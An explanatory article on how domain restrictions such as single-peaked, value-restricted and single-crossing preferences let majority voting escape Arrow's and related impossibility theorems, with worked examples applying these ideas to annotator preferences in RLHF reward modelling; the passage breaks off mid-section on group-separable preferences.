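# Domain restrictions that escape impossibility theorems, and whether AI feedback, deployments and populations satisfy them

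## What does it mean to escape an impossibility theorem by restricting its domain?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule can meet every requirement on some list, even though each one looks reasonable on its own. The most famous ones come from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Others come from algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people equally, and from population ethics, which studies outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

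Impossibility theorems concern rules that must give an answer in every logically possible case, or at least in a very wide range of them. The set of cases a rule must handle is its domain, and a domain restriction removes some cases from that set. A rule may be able to meet all the other requirements together on the cases that remain. Domain restrictions matter for AI because developers train AI systems on the judgements of many people who disagree. A developer who fits one objective to those judgements is making a collective decision, knowingly or not.

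### Three voters and a cycle

Three people and three options are enough to show the trouble. Call the options A, B and C. They are the alternatives, and the list of everybody's rankings is a profile. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered in 1785 that a profile like this one has a strange property:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
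| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The result is a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is coherent. No alternative is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other alternative head to head.

When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which everyone's preferences stay the same but the winner depends on which votes come first. If the group starts with A against B and B against C, then A and B reach the final and A wins. If it starts with A against C and B against C, then C and B reach the final and B wins.

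Three voters who each rank the three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle arises in only 12 of them, when the voters hold the three rankings in the table, in any order, or the reverse of those rankings, in any order.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, wanted to know in 1951 whether some rule other than majority voting could do better. Instead of trying out rules one by one, he started from conditions that a rule for producing a collective ranking ought to meet. In their modern form there are five:

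- Universal domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile, however odd the rankings in it.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two against each other, whatever they think of a third.
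- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives no rule meets all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

A domain restriction drops universal domain, the condition that a voting rule must give a result for every possible profile of preferences. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three alternatives, so a rule for three voters must cover 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow required this because people choose a voting rule before they know how the votes will fall, without "any prior knowledge of the tastes of individuals". This reason is weaker when they do have such knowledge. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pie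 to be shared among people who each care only about the size of their own slice. A rule for dividing that pie need not cover preferences for a smaller slice.

### What a restriction does to the theorem

A restriction leaves Arrow's theorem true but removes profiles that the proof needs. Typical proofs require that people may rank some three alternatives in any way, and they use the independence condition to carry conclusions from one profile to another. If a restriction removes enough profiles, the proof can no longer take these steps.

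If we remove the 12 cyclic profiles from the 216, majority voting yields a ranking for each of the remaining 204. It still respects unanimity and compares alternatives two at a time. No voter is a dictator, since for each voter there is a remaining profile in which the other two outvote that person. These four of Arrow's conditions therefore hold together on a domain one eighteenth smaller than the full one.

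Not every restriction works this well. As Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) recount in *Arrow on domain conditions*, Arrow devoted two chapters of his book to restricted domains, including an economy of selfish consumers. When selfish people divide a single good, everyone's ranking is known in advance, because each person prefers a larger share. With many private goods, selfish people can still disagree about which bundle is best, and Barberà and colleagues survey a series of results in which the rule is again dictatorial. Whether a restriction escapes an impossibility theorem depends on which cases it excludes, and even one that sounds severe can leave in the cases that cause the problem.

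Restricting a domain can also change what the other conditions mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that includes Zelig, a conformist who always adopts the ranking of whoever sits nearest. Because Zelig always agrees with another member, he is never outvoted, so majority voting makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only copies others. Anyone who restricts a domain therefore has to check the other conditions again on the smaller domain.

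The best-known restriction that succeeds is single-peakedness, which requires that the alternatives lie along one line and that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite.

In algorithmic fairness, the restriction is that groups have equal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome a system predicts, such as repaying a loan. Certain attractive standards of equal treatment conflict when base rates differ, and equal base rates can remove the conflict.

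In population ethics, the restriction is to fixed-population cases, in which the same people exist under every option. The field's impossibility theorems rely on options that change who exists or how many people exist, so they don't apply to these cases.

### Four distinctions

Conditions of this kind are usually sufficient, but not necessary, to prevent majority cycles. Suppose two more voters join the three cyclic voters, and both rank C first, A second and B last. C now beats A by four to one, A beats B by four to one, and C beats B by three to two. The majority ranking is C, A, B, even though the profile still contains the three voters who form a cycle on their own. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give a similar example in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* to warn against the common mistake of assuming that a data set must contain a majority cycle if it fails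 one of the standard conditions.

A domain restriction that holds for nearly all voters may not prevent cycles. Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C and 50 rank B, C, A. With only those two rankings, no cycle is possible. Adding one voter who ranks C, A, B creates a cycle, because A then beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. But if the two large groups number 60 and 40, A still beats both B and C after the extra voter is added. So we can conclude little from the share of exceptions without knowing the margins. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and alternatives grew, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that randomness can make them much rarer.

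Some restrictions are claims about the world, and others are limits that a designer sets. The assumption that pie-eaters are selfish is a claim, and it could be false. A designer might instead limit a rule to certain cases, or accept only ballots that fit an agreed line-up of the alternatives. Such a stipulation cannot be false, but it leaves people without an answer when an excluded case arises. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat whether a restriction holds as a question of fact. They study how to rank AI models on benchmarks, with measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. They reject universal domain because such measures behave in systematic ways, and then check which restrictions the benchmark data satisfy.

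Last, it matters whether the condition has to hold for one observed profile or for every profile that might arise. A researcher with a finished survey can check its single profile for a cycle, but someone who commits to a rule beforehand needs the condition to hold for any profile that might come in. The economist Paul Samuelson held that welfare economics needs only one profile. On that view Arrow's theorem does not apply, because its independence condition restricts how a rule treats different profiles.

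The set of 204 profiles is less useful for a rule fixed in advance. Each of the six rankings appears in many harmless profiles, so telling individual voters which rankings to avoid can't exclude only the 12 cyclic ones. If voters choose independently from a common list, the list must omit at least one ranking from each of the two circles to prevent cycles. That leaves at most four rankings, which make 64 profiles, so the rule excludes at least 140 harmless profiles along with the 12 cyclic ones.

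### How comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used method for training language models towards behaviour that people approve of. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, x and y, and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, assigns each response a single number, r(x) or r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns those numbers into a probability:

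P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose both scores start at 0, so the formula gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the annotator picks x. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice, which here is −ln(0.5), about 0.69. One correction of step size 1 raises r(x) to 0.5 and lowers r(y) to −0.5. The gap is now 1, so the probability of x rises to 0.73 and the penalty for the same choice falls to 0.31. If seven annotators in ten prefer x, repeated corrections settle at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, where the formula gives x a probability of 0.7.

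That arithmetic assumes the two scores can change independently. In a real reward model, all scores depend on the same parameters, so each correction also shifts the scores of responses that nobody has compared. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

### Annotators as voters

In the language of voting, the annotators are the voters, the possible responses to a prompt are the alternatives, and the fitting procedure is the voting rule. Under ideal conditions, that rule is the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly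 chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each option a single number and numbers are ordered. Trained on the three voters whose majority preferences form a cycle, it would give A, B and C equal scores, since each wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. It would also give equal scores if every voter were indifferent among the three, so the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

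Borda scoring violates independence. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three to two. But B gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for A. If C is dropped from the data, A gets the higher reward. Restricting annotators' preferences to prevent cycles would not by itself fix this, because it makes majority voting consistent, and standard reward modelling is a different rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects move closer to majority voting by keeping only the majority's preference on each pair before they fit the scores. That procedure ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which matches the majority ranking whenever one exists.

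Even the Borda reading is an idealisation. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists ways it fails in practice, for example when pipelines show annotators too many long or controversial responses.

The domain condition is easy to overlook, as an early attempt to apply Arrow's theorem to RLHF shows. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concluded that no voting rule can align AI systems through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. He listed four of Arrow's conditions but did not state universal domain. In his example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. The majority preferences form a cycle, with 55% preferring output 1 to 2, 75% preferring 2 to 3, and 70% preferring 3 to 1. The argument therefore needs annotators who might disagree in that pattern, and whether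 they do is an empirical question.

RLHF also differs from an election in several ways. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that voters typically each rank the same short list of candidates, while each RLHF annotator sees only a small part of an unlimited set of possible responses. RLHF data seldom contain the full individual rankings that a domain restriction describes. An election also only needs to pick a winner, whereas a reward model's scores must generalize to responses, prompts and users not in its training data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly call results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF.

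Generalisation can cause failures that are separate from Arrow's theorem. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This violates weak Pareto, which ordinary voting rules easily satisfy.

The same features may also narrow the domain. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most work on alignment and social choice treats responses as unstructured options. The paper instead gives them positions in a space of features, and finds the closest parallel in the literature on restricted domains. How many rankings this excludes depends on where the responses lie in that space. Suppose each annotator judges responses by a personal weighted sum of two features. Any three responses that do not lie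 on one straight line can then be ranked in all six orders, so Condorcet's cycle remains possible. If the three do lie on a line, only two strict orders are possible, each the reverse of the other, and no majority cycle can occur.

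## Why do single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles?

The economist Duncan Black observed in 1948 that committees often vote on quantities, such as a tax rate or the school-leaving age, and that preferences about these tend to be single-peaked. He proved that when they are, some option beats or ties every other option in a majority vote. Arrow found the same condition independently, and Igersheim traces their dispute over who found it first in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*.

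### The definition

Suppose a developer has to settle how an AI assistant responds when someone asks about combining two medicines. There are four policies, from least to most cautious:

- A: answer in full.
- B: answer in full, with a warning.
- C: give general information and refer the person to a pharmacist.
- D: decline to answer.

The line A–B–C–D is a plausible axis for these policies. Five voters rank them as follows:

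| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | C | B | A | D |
| 5 | D | C | B | A |

A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, whenever an alternative x lies between the voter's favourite and another alternative y, the voter prefers x to y. A profile is single-peaked if one axis works for every voter. Voter 2 likes B best, so must prefer C to D. The definition doesn't restrict how voters compare alternatives on opposite sides of their favourite, so voter 2 can rank A last while voter 3, who also likes B best, ranks A second. People who want as little or as much caution as possible also fit the definition, with their peaks at the ends of the axis.

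A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley. A ranking has a valley if, for some three alternatives, the voter ranks the one that lies between the other two on the axis below both of them. If there is a valley, the voter's favourite lies to one side of the middle alternative, and the voter prefers the alternative on the far side to the middle one, although the middle one is nearer to the favourite. The definition of single-peaked preferences forbids this. Conversely, if a voter prefers y to x although x lies between y and the favourite, then x is the bottom of a valley.

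Voters with single-peaked preferences can disagree sharply about which policy is best, but they need only agree on how the policies are ordered along a single dimension.

### Black's theorem

If the number of voters n is odd, ordering them by their favourites from left to right along the axis puts one voter in the middle. That voter's favourite is the median peak. The favourites in the example are A, B, B, C and D, so the median peak is B.

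The median peak beats any alternative to its left. The middle voter and everyone further right prefer the median peak, because for each of them it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the alternative. Together they number at least (n + 1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers alternatives to the right, so the median peak is the Condorcet winner. In the example, B beats A by four votes to one, C by three to two, and D by four to one.

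Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles among the alternatives that a Condorcet winner beats, as Elkind and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle, and let y be the one that lies between the other two on the axis. Let x be the alternative that beats y, and let z be the remaining one, so that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. More than half the voters prefer x to y, and more than half prefer z to x. These two majorities must share at least one voter, who ranks z first, x second and y last. But a single-peaked voter never ranks the middle of three alternatives last, so the cycle cannot exist. Longer cycles are impossible too, because with an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings every pair has a winner, and any longer cycle would then contain a cycle of three.

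The majority preferences therefore form a complete ranking, which we can find by applying Black's theorem, removing the winner and repeating. With B removed from the example, the voters' favourites among A, C and D are A, C, A, C and D. Ordered along the axis, these are A, A, C, C and D, so the median, C, comes second. With C removed as well, A beats D by three to two. The majority ranking is therefore B, C, A, D. None of the five voters holds this ranking, because different voters are the median at different stages. It is still single-peaked on the same axis, as Elkind and colleagues prove it always is when the number of voters is odd.

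### Arrow's conditions, even electorates and ties

When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd and at least three, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's five conditions except universal domain. It meets the ordering condition, which it fails on the full domain, and it still satisfies weak Pareto and independence. No voter is a dictator, because if one voter ranks the policies A, B, C, D and everyone else ranks them D, C, B, A, the majority ranking is D, C, B, A.

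Once the axis is fixed, each voter can hold any ranking that fits it, whatever rankings the others hold. The restriction is therefore usable when someone has to choose a voting rule before seeing the votes. For three alternatives on the axis A–B–C, the permitted rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. The two excluded rankings, ACB and CAB, both put B last, and each belongs to a different one of the two sets of three rankings that produce a cycle. Preventing cycles requires excluding at least one ranking from each set, so single-peakedness excludes as few rankings as possible here.

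Borda scoring can fail to select the Condorcet winner even when preferences are single-peaked. It does so in the earlier example of five annotators, whose preferences are single-peaked on the axis A–B–C.

With an even number of voters, majority contests can tie. Suppose two voters rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A, which are both single-peaked on the axis A–B–C. A ties with C and C ties with B, so a consistent ranking would require A to at least tie with B. But all four voters prefer B to A, so majority rule fails Arrow's ordering condition. Outright victories still never form a cycle, and every alternative from one of the two middle peaks to the other is unbeaten, in this case B and C. According to Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, Black left the choice between them to a chair. Giving the chair a casting vote in every tied contest restores a full ranking, because it has the same effect as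 counting the chair's ballot twice, which makes the number of single-peaked ballots odd.

Ties within a voter's own ranking can do more harm. Suppose that, of five voters, two rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A, and two put C first and are indifferent between A and B. Then A beats B by two to one with two abstentions, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by three to two. Majority preferences form a cycle, even though no voter's ranking has a valley. The definition rules this case out because B lies between A and C, so a voter whose favourite is C must strictly prefer B to A. Indifference between alternatives on opposite sides of a favourite is less serious, because it can produce tied contests but no cycles.

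### How many rankings fit an axis

The last alternative in a single-peaked ranking must be at one end of the axis. The next-to-last must be at one end of what remains, and so on up the ranking. Each step allows two choices until only one alternative is left, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m alternatives are single-peaked.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Rankings that fit a given axis | Share |
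|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

Of the eight permitted rankings of the four medicine policies, one has its peak at A, three at B, three at C and one at D. If five voters picked rankings at random, the chance that all five would fit the axis A–B–C–D is one in 243. With ten policies, the chance that even a single random ranking would fit is about one in 7,000. Real people do not rank at random, and they may all fit where an axis shapes their opinions. But the condition is hard to meet with a long list of alternatives, since one misplaced pair far down one person's ranking violates it.

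Two voters can be enough to violate single-peakedness on every possible axis. If one ranks A, B, C, D and the other D, B, C, A, then A and D must be the ends of the axis, because each is one voter's last choice. Whether B or C is placed next to A, C lies between two alternatives that one of the voters prefers to it. However, two voters with strict rankings cannot produce a majority cycle, so this profile is harmless. Weaker conditions, such as value restriction, allow more of these harmless profiles.

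### Finding an axis when nobody supplies one

Trying every axis is impractical for long lists, since even ten alternatives have more than 1.8 million orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. Elkind and colleagues describe a much quicker method that builds the axis from the outside in.

The method starts with the alternatives that at least one voter ranks last, which must go at the ends of the axis. If there are three or more, one would have to lie between two others. A voter who ranks it last would then prefer the alternatives on both sides of it, which single-peaked preferences rule out, so no axis exists. The preferences of Condorcet's three voters fail at this step, because A, B and C each come last for one of them.

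In the medicine example, only A and D ever come last, so they take the two ends. Voter 1 prefers both A and B to C, so C can't lie between them and must stand next to D. Voter 5's ranking similarly forces B to stand next to A, which gives the axis A–B–C–D from the rankings alone. On longer lists, the method repeats the same two steps. It finds the remaining alternatives that some voter ranks below all the other remaining ones, then checks whether any voter's ranking forces them to one side. The running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives, which is about the time it takes to read the data.

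Some profiles are single-peaked on many axes. Suppose all voters agree on which three alternatives are best, but not on their order. Those three must then be adjacent on the axis, and reversing their order there keeps every voter's preferences single-peaked. Each shared top group can be arranged in two directions, so the number of valid axes is always a power of two, and it is at least two because the whole axis can be reversed. Majority voting works without anyone knowing which axis is correct or what it means, since pairwise votes alone determine the winner.

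The quick method needs complete rankings. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) proves that if voters rank only some pairs, deciding whether an axis exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The paper gives an efficient method for rankings that cover every option but contain ties, and another for incomplete rankings when the axis is known beforehand. With partial comparisons, such as the few that a typical annotator makes, it is therefore much easier to test a candidate axis than to find one.

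### Voting rules that nobody can manipulate

Arrow's theorem takes voters' preferences as given, while the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns whether voters have reason to report them honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick one winner, can elect any of at least three alternatives, and are defined for every possible profile of preferences. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some profile in which a voter can get a better result by misreporting.

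Single-peakedness removes this obstacle too. Each voter names a favourite on a fixed axis, and the rule chooses the median. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median cannot change the result by reporting a point further left. Reporting a point to the right of the median either changes nothing or moves the result further right, away from the voter's favourite. The same holds in reverse for voters on the other side, and the middle voter already gets their favourite.

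If the rule averages the votes instead, a voter can gain by exaggerating. With the medicine policies A to D numbered 1 to 4, the five favourites average 2.4, which rounds to policy B. Voter 4, who wants C, could claim to want D and raise the average to 2.6, which rounds to C. Under the median rule, the same exaggeration leaves the result at B.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. He considered rules that add n − 1 "phantom" votes, which the designer fixes in advance, to the votes of the n real voters and then choose the median of all 2n − 1. Moulin proved that these are the only rules that treat all voters alike, never choose an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, and leave no voter a reason to lie. The result holds whether n is odd or even. Moulin assumed that voters report only their favourites, but later work showed that allowing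 full rankings adds no new rules.

Five voters on the medicine question require four phantoms. If two are at A and two at D, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, B. If all four are at D, the result is the most cautious favourite among the real voters, which is D. If three are at D and one is at A, the result is the second most cautious favourite, C. There are 35 ways to place four phantoms on four policies, so 35 rules meet Moulin's requirements. A designer can favour caution by placing more phantoms at D, without giving any voter a reason to exaggerate.

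Phantom votes can also make the median match the average. With five voters on a scale from 0 to 1, the phantoms would go at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If four people want 0 and one wants 1, the median of all nine votes is 0.2, the same as the average of the five real votes. The two can differ when some voters want something between 0 and 1.

This protection depends on people's real preferences having a single peak. Suppose voter 1 thinks that a warning gives false reassurance and ranks the policies A, D, C, B. If they honestly report A, the median stays at B, their worst outcome. If they falsely report D, the median moves to C, which they prefer. Asking people only for their favourites hides such preferences but does not remove the incentive to misreport.

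### Cycles return in two dimensions

Caution is rarely the only thing that people care about in an answer. Suppose responses also differ in how much detail they give, with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 6. Three voters each have an ideal combination and prefer whichever response lies nearer to it. Voter 1's ideal is caution 1 and detail 1, or (1, 1). Voter 2's is (4, 3), and voter 3's is (1, 5). They compare three responses, P at (0, 2), Q at (4, 2) and R at (2, 5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from an ideal to a response is the squared gap in caution plus the squared gap in detail:

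| Voter | To P | To Q | To R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 17 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 8 | Q, R, P |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | 1 | R, P, Q |

This is Condorcet's cycle. Each voter has one ideal point and likes responses less the further they are from it, which is the natural two-dimensional version of a single peak. But P, Q and R form a triangle, so none of them lies between the other two. The proof needs a middle option that some voter ranks below the other two, so it does not apply here.

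Taking the median on each dimension separately does not help. The median ideal is 1 for caution and 3 for detail, and (1, 3) beats any response that differs from it on only one dimension. But voters 1 and 2 prefer (2, 2), which differs on both. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) describes procedures for deciding one dimension at a time as a way to create stability that majority preferences alone do not provide.

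In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a two-dimensional question has a stable winner. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his condition. If no more than one voter's ideal lies at a given point, that point is stable only if the remaining voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move the outcome in exactly opposite directions. For three voters who prefer nearer options, this means one voter's ideal must lie on the line between the other two. Moving voter 2's ideal from (4, 3) to (1, 3) would achieve this, and (1, 3) would then beat every other option. If voter 2's ideal were at (1.01, 3) instead, it would be slightly off the line and no point would be stable.

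The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far the trouble extends when Plott's condition fails. Voters who prefer nearer options then have majority cycles that take in the entire space, so someone who controls the agenda can lead them from any point to any other. The three voters above need only three votes to reach an outcome that all of them dislike. Each row of this table beats the row before it by two votes to one:

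| Response (caution, detail) | Squared distance from voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| (0, 3) | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| (2, 6) | 26 | 13 | 2 |
| (5, 0) | 17 | 10 | 41 |

The last response is further from every voter's ideal than the first. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to a much wider class of preferences, which need not depend on distance.

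Political scientists often call this chaos, but Miller argues that the word may be too strong. When Plott's condition holds, all the lines that leave no more than half of the ideal points on either side pass through one point. When it nearly holds, they all cross a small circle, which Miller's chapter calls the yolk. A single vote can move the outcome further from the circle's centre by at most twice the radius. The three voters above have a yolk with a radius of about 1.1, which is large enough for a few votes to lead to a bad result. With voter 2 at (1.01, 3), the radius shrinks to about 0.005, and an agenda setter would need at least 100 votes to move the outcome one unit further from the centre. So when Plott's condition nearly holds, cycles are still everywhere, but they are hard to exploit.

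Requiring more than a simple majority is another defence. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. A 64% threshold would not help a committee of three, because two of the three members are enough to meet it, as they did in every vote in the agenda above.

Adding dimensions makes people's rankings easier to fit, so single-peakedness rules out less. Elkind and colleagues examine a definition that uses several axes and constrains a voter only where one alternative lies between two others on every axis. With two axes, every profile of up to four alternatives satisfies this definition, including those with majority cycles. With three axes, every profile of up to 16 alternatives does.

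## Which weaker conditions, such as value restriction, also prevent cycles?

Single-peakedness excludes many harmless profiles, such as the earlier pair of voters who ranked A, B, C, D and D, B, C, A. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition that applies to three alternatives at a time and needs no axis. Sen (1966) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* that it covers single-peakedness and several other conditions that economists had already found.

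### Never best, never worst, never middle

A profile satisfies value restriction if every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks best of the three, or one that no voter ranks worst, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Different sets of three may meet the condition in different ways.

Single-peaked preferences always meet the "never worst" form because, of any three alternatives on the axis, no voter ranks the middle one last. Preferences can also meet it without being single-peaked. The two voters above do so for every set of three, because two people can rank at most two of the three alternatives last.

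The "never best" form could arise when annotators compare a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Those who want the information may find the partial answer useless, and those who think it dangerous may find even a partial answer too revealing, so nobody would rank the partial answer first. Economists call preferences single-caved when each voter has a least favourite point on an axis and likes alternatives more the further they are from it. These preferences always satisfy "never best".

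### The six rankings of three alternatives

The six strict rankings of A, B and C divide into two cyclic trios:

- Forward trio: ABC, BCA and CAB.
- Backward trio: ACB, BAC and CBA.

If voters hold all three rankings of either trio, value restriction fails, because every alternative is first in one of those rankings, second in another and last in the third.

If at least one ranking is missing from each trio, value restriction holds. ABC and ACB are the only rankings that put A first, for example, so if nobody holds either of them, A is never best. There are nine ways to remove one ranking from each trio, and Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, match each of them to one form of the condition:

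| | ACB missing | BAC missing | CBA missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC missing | A never best | C never worst | B never middle |
| BCA missing | C never middle | B never best | A never worst |
| CAB missing | B never worst | A never middle | C never best |

A set of rankings therefore violates value restriction exactly when it contains a whole trio, so a set that satisfies the condition can include at most four of the six rankings. To test a longer list of alternatives, a researcher checks each set of three separately. Ten alternatives contain 120 such sets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

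### Sen's theorem

Sen proved that if a profile satisfies value restriction and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. When every voter has a strict ranking, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter:

- Someone prefers both A to B and B to C, so that person's ranking is ABC.
- Someone prefers both B to C and C to A, so that person's ranking is BCA.
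- Someone prefers both C to A and A to B, so that person's ranking is CAB.

The profile then contains the whole forward trio, which value restriction forbids. A cycle in the other direction would require the backward trio, which value restriction also forbids. Longer cycles are impossible for the same reason as with single-peaked preferences.

Here too, the odd number serves only to prevent ties. Without it, outright victories still never form a cycle.

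Sen's original theorem also allows voters to be indifferent between alternatives. An alternative tied for first place then counts as both best and middle, and one tied for last counts as both middle and worst. The odd-number requirement then applies, for every set of three alternatives, to the number of voters who are not indifferent among all three. Elsholtz and List instead require that an odd number of voters have a strict preference on each pair, which is easier to check.

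Value restriction also removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose an odd number of voters choose from a fixed list of rankings that satisfies the condition, and the rule elects the Condorcet winner, A. A voter who prefers B to A cannot make B win by submitting another ranking from the list, because this voter is not part of the majority that prefers A to B, and that majority still defeats B.

### In what sense is value restriction necessary?

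Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, asked which restrictions are necessary to guarantee consistent majorities. The answer applies when each voter may choose freely from a list of permitted rankings. If the list contains a whole trio, some distribution of voters over it produces a cycle, as in the earlier profile of 50 voters for ABC, 50 for BCA and one for CAB. The same pattern works for any odd number of voters from three upwards. So for strict rankings and a fixed odd number of voters, a list guarantees consistent majorities if and only if it satisfies value restriction.

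This does not make value restriction necessary for any particular profile, as the earlier example of two more voters joining Condorcet's three showed.

Sen and Pattanaik also found the condition a list must satisfy to guarantee a consistent ranking for every number of voters, even or odd, which they named extremal restriction. If any voter ranks three alternatives x, y, z, then every voter who prefers z to x must rank them z, y, x. With strict rankings, the list can contain at most two rankings of any three alternatives, and those two must either be exact opposites or differ only in the order of two adjacent alternatives. For a committee with an even number of members, giving the chair a casting vote is a much milder remedy than imposing this restriction.

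### Single-crossing preferences

A profile of preferences is single-crossing, or order-restricted as some economists call it, if the voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers one is to one side of everyone who prefers the other. Single-peakedness lines up the alternatives instead. Economists first used single-crossing to study income tax, where poorer voters tend to favour higher rates than richer ones.

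Annotators could fit this pattern if they agree about what each response is like but differ in how much they value one quality. Suppose everyone rates response A at 6 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, B at 4 and 1, and C at 3 and 4. Each annotator adds the helpfulness rating to the caution rating multiplied by a personal weight:

| Annotator | Weight on caution | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
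|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | C, A, B |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 15 | C, B, A |

As the weight grows, a more cautious response can move above a less cautious one in the ranking but can never move back below it. The profile is not single-peaked on any axis, because each of the three responses comes last in someone's ranking.

With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is the ranking of the voter in the middle of the line. If that voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side, because opinion on the pair switches only once. The middle voter and that side form a majority. In the example, the majority ranking is annotator 2's: C, A, B. Single-peaked profiles don't always have this property, as the medicine example showed.

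Single-crossing profiles always satisfy value restriction. In a cyclic trio, each voter ranks some pair of alternatives the opposite way from both others. Each would therefore have to come first or last among the three in the single-crossing order, which is impossible because one of them must be in the middle.

Earlier, two features could produce all six rankings of three responses because each annotator's weights could be positive or negative. If every annotator gives helpfulness a positive weight, dividing each annotator's scores by that weight leaves only the weight on caution to vary, and at most four of the six rankings remain. But if annotators also differ in how much they value a third quality, such as brevity, a single number no longer captures each annotator's preferences, and cycles can return.

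### Group-separable preferences

Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives can be split into two groups so that each voter prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. Group-separability can arise when people settle a large question before a smaller one.

Suppose that a user asks how to pick a lock. Response A is a detailed answer, B is a short answer and C is a refusal. Annotators first decide whether the assistant should answer at all, and then which answer is better:

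| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
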